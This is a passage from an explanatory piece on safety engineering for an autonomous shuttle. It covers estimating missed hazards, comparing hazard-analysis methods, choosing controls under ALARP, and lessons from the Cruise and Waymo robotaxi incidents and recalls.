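| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated missed by both | 11.5 | 0.9 |

By the end, each company had found about 85 to 88 per cent of the estimated total. Webster and Kemp's formulas give somewhat higher averages for the number of hazards missed by both: 14 midway (standard deviation 7) and 1.3 at the end (standard deviation 1.4).

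These figures depend on how the auditors matched the hazards. One company listed "human error", while the other listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical manuals. An auditor could count these as one match, three or none. Some of the differences between the lists arose because the companies had designed different equipment, but each company also missed hazards that look obvious. One left out excessive vibration, and the other left out inadequate ventilation.

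The two companies gave the same severity to only 23 of the 35 hazards that both found. For two of the 35, one company rated the severity negligible and the other catastrophic. Differences in design explained most of the discrepancies. Where design does not explain the difference, a company that underrates a hazard may stop looking for controls too soon.

### When both teams have the same blind spot

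The capture-recapture estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every cause is equally easy to find. Suppose that people with ordinary safety training can recognise 50 causes, and that there are 20 more that neither team can recognise because nobody on either team understands the learned detector. The two teams in the example would still list 40 and 30 causes, with 24 shared, so the estimate would still be 50. But the true total would be 70, and the teams would have missed 24 causes rather than the four the estimate implies.

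The eight HAZOP teams show how large this error can be. Mukharror, Hakim and colleagues' results for each kind of scenario imply that two of those teams, chosen at random, would on average cover 3.5 kinds each and share about 1.8. The estimate would then be 3.5 × 3.5/1.8, or about seven kinds in all, whereas the experts had listed 18. The teams' lists overlap because everyone thinks of a blocked outlet, but no team considered corrosion, and the overlap gives no evidence of it.

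A careless second team can also make the first team's analysis look complete. In an example from Caseley and colleagues, one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 20, all of them among the 30. The estimated total is 30, which suggests that the first team found everything, but the second team may have found only the easy ones.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose there are only 50 causes, and the teams' methods differ so much that their lists overlap as little as possible. Lists of 40 and 30 must still share 20 causes. Together the teams have found all 50, but the estimate is 40 × 30/20 = 60, which is ten too many. But teams with similar training are more likely to miss the same causes, so the shuttle's makers should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. They should also keep the teams apart until both have finished. If both start from the same checklist or language model's draft,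 their lists will overlap more and the estimated number of missing causes will fall, even if they have found nothing extra.

Accident reports can be used to measure how much a hazard analysis missed, because they do not depend on what the team thought of. Caseley and colleagues cite experiments by Suokas in which HAZOP studies identified 71 per cent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one of his cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. A new vehicle has no accident reports to compare against, however, and even a long accident record may not include every hazard.

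The makers can apply the same arithmetic to CH1.6 by having two teams list controls for the same causes. Controls are harder to match, because "slow down beside parked cars" and "slow down where the view is blocked" overlap without being the same. Somebody who belongs to neither team should decide which controls match before anyone calculates the estimate.

### Does the choice of method matter?

Analysts can also look for missing causes by using a second method. They can use fault tree analysis (FTA), which works back from an unwanted event; STPA, which examines a system's commands; or failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts with the ways each component could fail and follows the effects upwards through the system.

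Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared these three methods with 21 students in Stuttgart. The students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements that the groups wrote, which are closer to controls than to causes.

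| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The three shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that the researchers divided each method's output by the combined output of all three. They had no independent list of what the students should have found, so the experiment compares how much each method produced and can't show how complete any of them was. STPA's share therefore doesn't mean that it missed the other 56 per cent of the requirements. STPA users took about a third longer than FTA users and wrote nearly twice as many requirements. That favours STPA, but each average rests on only three group results, and most of the students had little experience of safety analysis.

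Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns a driver of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had analysed it with STPA and found 22 hazards. Another used FMEA, without reviewing those results, and found 21. Together they found 30 different hazards. The FMEA list did not include unnecessary automatic braking, and the STPA list did not include a failed switch from automatic to manual braking. Neither list included a hazard that the researchers classed as human error.

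The study had one analyst per method, so differences in the results could come from the method, the analyst or both. Each analyst still found hazards that the other missed, which shows that a second analysis can add a lot. The number of shared hazards is less certain. Sulaman and colleagues report 13, but they matched 13 FMEA hazards with only 11 from STPA, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each. With 13 shared, capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 35.5. Merging the FMEA hazards that match the same STPA hazard leaves 19 from FMEA and 22 from STPA, with 11 shared, and raises the estimated total to 38. This change in counting alone raises the estimated number missed by both analysts from 5.5 to 8.

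The comparison closest to the shuttle involves autonomous carriers that move containers around a port, on roads they share with trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), three researchers analysed the carriers with STPA and two with HAZOP. The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, many involving commands given late or in the wrong order. But the researchers did not count the scenarios, and the teams had exchanged some ideas while agreeing on a description of the system. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that the two analyses were complete.

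Heikkilä and colleagues explain why the methods can lead to different results. A HAZOP team looks for deviations from the intended design, on the assumption that the intended behaviour is safe. If the shuttle's glare software stops it on a railway crossing, exactly as its designers specified, nothing has deviated, so the guidewords may not lead the team to this case. An STPA team has to ask when giving the stop command would itself be hazardous, and the crossing is an obvious answer. STPA is also harder to use, because the team has to learn its terms and draw a diagram of the system's controllers, commands and feedback.

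### The dispute over completeness

Leveson concludes from such differences that older methods, including HAZOP and fault trees, assume too narrow a range of causes. They treat accidents as the result of failures or deviations, but in systems that rely on software, an accident can happen while every component works as intended. The cause may be a missing requirement, conflicting commands from two controllers, or an operator's misunderstanding of what the automation is doing. An expert could therefore apply an older method correctly and still miss the cause.

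Her main evidence is a 2022 comparison by Jamal and colleagues at a fertiliser plant. Before the plant started up, an expert HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed the need to cut off a seal gas supply when another part of the plant tripped. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA using only information from before start-up and without knowing about the fire. It had less than half the people and time of the HAZOP team, but it identified the causes of the fire and measures that would have prevented it.

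This result is striking, but it concerns one plant and one known incident. The HAZOP team had missed the cause of that incident, so STPA could not do worse than HAZOP on this test. A fairer trial would also include plants where a HAZOP team had found a serious cause in time, and would check whether an STPA team found it too. Leveson herself developed STPA, and Sulaman and colleagues note that people involved in developing the method also carried out earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, the STPA handbook gives no direct references for its claim that STPA found everything the older methods found in every comparison. In Sulaman and colleagues' study, the STPA analyst missed eight hazards that the FMEA analyst found.

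In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* (2016), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin calls it odd that people declare completeness impossible when analysis teams spend so much time discussing it. He proposes that a team first state a criterion for completeness, then show that it has identified every hazard the criterion covers. For example, the team can list all the objects in the system, their properties and the relations between them, then identify every hazard that can be expressed in those terms. Finally, the team asks what the criterion leaves out.

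For the shuttle, a small model might contain four objects: the shuttle, a pedestrian, the kerb and the stored map. They form six pairs, and the team asks what could go wrong between the two objects in each. Considering the kerb and the map together leads to the old kerb line (C4). A reviewer can confirm that the team considered all six pairs, which is much firmer evidence than the team's word that it thought hard. But the work grows quickly, as thirty objects form 435 pairs. Some causes also involve three objects at once, such as a parked car that hides a pedestrian from a camera (C3), and thirty objects form 4,060 groups of three.

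Ladkin's method can miss hazards if the model itself is wrong. The four-object model does not include the sun, so a team could complete every check on it without finding C1. A model of the Moerdijk reactor could have included both the catalyst and the warming chemical and still listed no reaction between them, because everyone believed there was none. Ladkin's last step is meant to catch such gaps, but a team has no list to check that step against.

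An example Ladkin gives in favour of his method also shows how hazard analyses can miss things. Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to show that a hazard analysis in one of Leveson's books was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that Jackson had missed. This doesn't show that Sanders found everything.

STPA users face the same difficulty, because they work from a diagram of the control structure. Heikkilä and colleagues found it very hard to judge whether such a diagram contained everything it needed. Leveson's argument is mainly about what a model should include, and Ladkin's is about how to check an analysis against the model. The shuttle's makers can follow both by putting software, remote staff and maintenance into the model alongside the hardware, then checking every pair of objects in it.

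The shuttle's makers should also state the limits of the model in the safety case, and extend the model when the shuttle meets something new in service. An entry might read: "The team considered every pair of objects in street model 2.1. The model does not include animals, floodwater or people lying in the road." A reviewer who knows that the street floods every winter can object to that entry straight away, but would find it much harder to object if the makers had written only "all credible causes identified".

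## Choosing among the candidate controls

The shuttle's makers will not fit every control on their list, because some cost too much for what they achieve, some conflict with others, and some create new dangers. British safety practice requires the remaining risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Bloomfield and colleagues split the ALARP claim in two. The makers first show that they have identified the potential controls, which CH1.6 covers, and then that they have selected the practicable ones and turned them into requirements. A separate claim covers whether the risk is tolerable, meaning low enough for people to accept in return for the system's benefits.

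### What "reasonably practicable" means

In British law, a measure is reasonably practicable unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Court of Appeal set out this test in 1949, in a case about a miner's death. The test deliberately favours safety, because under ALARP a company cannot reject a measure just because its cost exceeds its benefit, as it could in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The cost has to exceed the benefit by a wide margin. The law does not fix the size of that margin, and engineers usually use a wider one where the risk is higher.

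Suppose the fleet of 100 shuttles will run for 2 million hours over ten years, and the makers value preventing one unmanaged blinding or harmful false alarm at £20,000. The value is low because most of these events hurt nobody. The shuttles already have the glare guard, and the team is considering the new cameras and a safer response to glare.

| Change | Events prevented in ten years | Value | Cost | Cost divided by value |
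|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the response to glare safer | 79 | £1.6 million | £0.4 million | 0.25 |
| Fit the new cameras instead | 119 | £2.4 million | £4 million | 1.7 |
| Fit the new cameras after the safer response | 40 | £0.8 million | £4 million | 5.0 |

If the makers treat a cost of more than three times the value as grossly disproportionate, the cameras pass the test against the present guard but fail it once the team has adopted the safer response, because fewer events then remain for the cameras to prevent. The outcome can therefore depend on the order in which a team considers its candidates, and a team that disliked an expensive removal could get it rejected by adopting a cheap mitigation first. The makers should record both comparisons.

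A short list of candidates makes the second half of the ALARP claim worthless. Suppose the team had listed only the cameras, and the supplier had quoted £9 million, almost four times their value. The team could then have rejected them and truthfully stated that it had adopted every reasonably practicable control on its list, although it had adopted none. It would not have considered the safer response, which would have prevented two-thirds as many events as the cameras for £0.4 million.

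The Department of Defense instead defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition does not require comparing cost with benefit. The authority still depends on the list of candidate controls, because it cannot ask for a control that nobody has proposed.

### Controls for a learned component

Bloomfield and colleagues divide the possible improvements to a learned component into design and quality. Design improvements include extra layers in the network, a component that monitors itself, and an ensemble, which combines the answers of several networks. Quality improvements include more testing, trusted components, and automatic checks of the code in machine-learning libraries. Many of these are so expensive, slow or technically difficult that a project may be able to use only a few.

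An ensemble can be too slow as well as too expensive. If one pedestrian detector takes 40 milliseconds to process an image, five running in turn on the same computer take 200. At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels another 1.3 metres in the extra 160 milliseconds. Using five computers in parallel would avoid the delay, but the makers would have to buy, power and cool them, and verify the whole arrangement.

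The benefit of such a control is often harder to estimate than its cost. Suppose retraining the detector and verifying the result costs £1 million, and halving the number of missed pedestrians (C3) would be worth £1 million over the life of the fleet. The cost equals the value if retraining halves the misses on the street, as it does on the test images, but is five times the value if it cuts them by only a tenth. Whether the control is reasonably practicable therefore depends on the reduction on the street, which nobody has measured.

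The makers can measure how much the new detector reduces misses by running a trial version on recordings from one shuttle, without connecting it to the brakes. In ten days, a shuttle that passes 200 partly hidden pedestrians a day would record about 2,000. The old detector would miss about 200 of them. The new one would miss about 100 if the test images were representative, or 180 if the reduction was only a tenth. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 100 and 180. Somebody would have to mark the pedestrians in the recordings, but this costs far less than a fleet-wide change that doesn't work.

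Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a limited early deployment for doubts that recordings cannot settle, provided that the makers can justify the higher risk in that period. They consider millions of miles of road testing impracticable because of cost and time. A team should not reject a control merely because its benefit is uncertain, since rejecting it on that ground would excuse the makers from improving the component they understand least.

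### A more sensitive detector and more sudden stops

Controls can also conflict. The shuttle's detector gives each possible pedestrian a score, and the shuttle brakes hard when the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer people, but the shuttle also brakes for more shadows and lamp-posts, and a sudden stop can throw a standing passenger to the floor.

In the invented figures below, a partly hidden pedestrian steps in front of the shuttle 40 times in 100,000 hours, and the shuttle hits everyone the detector misses. One needless stop in 2,000 injures a passenger when some passengers are standing, and one in 20,000 does when all are seated.

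| Threshold | Share of pedestrians missed | Pedestrians hit | Needless sudden stops | People hurt, some passengers standing | People hurt, all passengers seated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 4.0 | 500 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 5% | 2.0 | 2,000 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Low | 2% | 0.8 | 12,000 | 6.8 | 1.4 |

With standing passengers, the medium threshold hurts the fewest people. But a pedestrian hit by a shuttle is likely to suffer worse injuries than a passenger who falls. If the makers give one injured pedestrian as much weight as ten injured passengers, the low threshold becomes the best of the three. Testing the detector cannot settle that weighting, so the safety case should state and justify it.

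Removing the standing places largely resolves the conflict, because the low threshold then hurts the fewest people whether or not pedestrians count for more. But each shuttle then carries fewer passengers, and a driver behind who doesn't expect the shuttle to stop could still run into it. The makers would have to add these rear-end collisions to the table before choosing.

Uber's one-second suppression of braking, before the Tempe crash, settled the same conflict in favour of fewer needless stops.

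### When no control is feasible

If a team finds no usable control on its list, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest redesigning the system, limiting its use, or considering whether the risk is tolerable as it stands. For a learned component, the team could also add a monitor around it or rely more on operators where that is safe. If the team still cannot demonstrate that the risk is tolerable and ALARP, it should consider not deploying the system.

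These answers have very different effects. Suppose the makers had found no workable control for C3 and kept the high threshold. At 4.0 pedestrians hit per 100,000 hours, a fleet that runs 200,000 hours a year would hit eight a year. If two of the ten streets on the route accounted for three-quarters of the partly hidden pedestrians, leaving those streets out would reduce the number hit to two a year. Running only on a closed track would reduce it almost to zero, but the shuttle would no longer serve the streets.

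Judging the risk tolerable would leave the number at eight. The makers therefore need particularly good grounds for that judgment, and they should not be the only people who make it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that society may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a traditional one, and that people who work with a system can receive training that the public does not. A pedestrian on the footpath has had no training and may not know the shuttle has no driver.

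A team may also find no feasible control because it stopped looking too early. Before accepting this conclusion, the team should return to the hazard and search again with prompts such as Haddon's strategies, preferably with people who were not at the first meeting.

### When a control introduces a new failure

The makers also have to analyse each control they adopt. Hawkins and colleagues require a new failure analysis after each design change, because a system can meet all of its safety requirements and still do something else hazardous. The makers repeat the analysis until it finds no new failure that requires another change.

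Their rule for repeating the analysis covers changes to the design, but a new limit on operation can also create a hazard. For example, if the shuttle avoids a street because of parked cars, its detour may take it past a school. The shuttle's makers should also repeat the analysis when they add limits or procedures.

A response intended to be safe can injure someone. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software classified the accident as a side-impact collision and began to pull over while she was pinned underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet, and she survived with severe injuries.

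Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the technical report. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. Because of these errors, the car moved on instead of making an emergency stop. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that the software had lost track of the woman after the first car hit her. When the pull-over began, the software also no longer took into account that the car had just run over a presumed pedestrian, and it did not detect her even though her legs were partly visible in one of the car's cameras.

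Pulling over is a reasonable response to a light side collision because it takes the car out of traffic. It is dangerous if somebody is under the car, so its safety depends on whether the software identifies the collision correctly. Hawkins and colleagues suggest an extra guideword for autonomous systems, "erroneous but credible", for information that is wrong but believable. An analyst who applied it to the collision software would ask what happens if the software reports a side impact when the car has run someone over, and would find that the car drags the person as it pulls over.

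The analyst could then work out when moving is justified. If *p* is the chance that someone is under the car, *D* is the harm from dragging them and *B* is the harm from blocking the lane, moving is better only when:

*pD* < *B*

If dragging a person is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for ten minutes, the car should move only when *p* is below one in 1,000. When the car has detected a person in front of it and then a collision, *p* is far above that threshold.

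*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* identifies two controls that could have prevented the dragging. The car could have waited for confirmation from remote staff before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, or Cruise could have kept a safety driver on board while it was still developing the technology. To confirm that the vehicle could move, remote staff would need a view underneath it or someone nearby who could look.

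Cruise's briefings also affected officials' ability to judge the control. According to Cruise's summary of the investigation, the company played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the pull-over, but did not verbally point out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators in the briefings. Even so, an official who heard only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman would have concluded that its response had worked.

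### Adding a control in service

After a system enters service, its makers can often restrict its operating area within hours, while a software fix takes weeks. Waymo's recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 show how differently a company can use the time before a fix is ready. The recalls all concern Waymo's own vehicles, so the company could change the software and the limits without waiting for owners to visit a garage.

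| Problem | Cause or circumstances | What Waymo did before a software fix | Remedy and latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Clearing the way took priority over staying still | No limit on operation reported | Software gave staying still priority; federal query open since November 2026 |
| Entering floodwater on faster roads | The car slowed for water but did not stop | Weather and map limits from the day of the incident | Software was still in development when Waymo filed the recall in May |
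| Entering freeway construction zones | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Freeway restrictions | Software on every driverless vehicle by 29 June; more entries from October |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | "Unusual circumstances", not explained further | Freeway service suspended | No remedy by late November |
| Misreading manual traffic control | Something temporarily obstructed an officer whose directions the car had followed | No limit on operation reported | Update finished on 6 November |

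In the school bus case, the first known event occurred on 22 September 2025, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. Engineers identified the cause in October, and the company finished installing the fix on 17 November, eight weeks after that event. In the meantime, police or other authorities issued 12 citations for the behaviour, though no collision occurred. Waymo could have kept the cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day, though it would have lost some trips.

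Before it decided on the recall, Waymo's safety board also reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Comparing the cars with human drivers can help show whether the risk was tolerable, but it cannot show that the risk was ALARP, because a car that breaks the rule less often than people do may still have a fault that engineers can fix in a few weeks.

Waymo acted faster on flooding, but NHTSA told the company to file an amended report with a description of the final remedy.

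### The freeway restrictions

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of incidents that led to the construction-zone recall. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

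Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause would be a conflict between controls, because a rule meant to keep the car away from one danger would have sent it into another. The school bus fault was also a conflict between two rules.

The June software recognized construction zones better, gave them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and to let remote staff help more after a car had entered one. Of these measures, only the new priority could have removed a cause. Better recognition makes the other cause rarer, while slowing down and remote help manage the entries that still occur.

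Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the software. The incidents that began in October are therefore evidence that the June remedy was insufficient. They do not show which part failed, since the new priority may have worked while the software still failed to recognise some zones.

Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that on 6 November Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars used freeways, to reduce their exposure to closures. Its cars have entered closed lanes too few times since 1 October to measure how much this helped, but the three entries on 9 November show that it did not remove the cause.

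California's Department of Motor Vehicles then imposed a wider limit on 11 November, barring Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state after three entered a construction zone on 5 November and another tried to get past highway patrol cars the next day. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Straits Times, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo's cars still run on surface streets, so the ban moves some trips to roads with more pedestrians and junctions.

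On 19 November Waymo filed the recall for closed lanes, which covers about 4,500 vehicles, and another for manual traffic control, where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company had finished the traffic-control update two weeks before filing.

A system's overall safety record can improve while a particular cause of harm remains uncontrolled. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, and nobody was hurt when its cars drove into closed lanes. But road workers stand in those lanes, and a low crash rate across all roads gives them little protection if cars keep driving in.

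### Lifting a limit and withdrawing a control

The Californian ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

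Such evidence takes time to collect from ordinary driving. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times in 37 days, or about once every five days. If the next remedy cut the rate to a tenth, they would enter one about once every 46 days. To support a claim of that reduction with 95 per cent confidence, Waymo would need about 139 days without an entry, at the same amount of freeway driving. A few test cars would take far longer. The company could get evidence sooner by staging closures on a test track, with misplaced cones, missing signs and workers who wave traffic through. However, the track might not reproduce whatever confused the cars on the road.

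Before imposing a limit, the shuttle's makers should decide what evidence would justify lifting it, because pressure to lift it grows as passengers complain. They could then lift it in stages, starting on one street in daylight, and keep the ability to restore it within minutes.

Withdrawing a control needs the same care. Suppose staff have checked the route each morning for six months and never found a moved kerb (C4). A manager may want to end the checks, but finding none in 180 mornings is compatible with a kerb being moved as often as once in 60 mornings. The staff may also have been reporting broken railings and overgrown hedges that hide pedestrians, although the hazard log lists the check only under C4. Before ending the checks, the makers should ask the staff what else they have found, and arrange another control for anything that matters.
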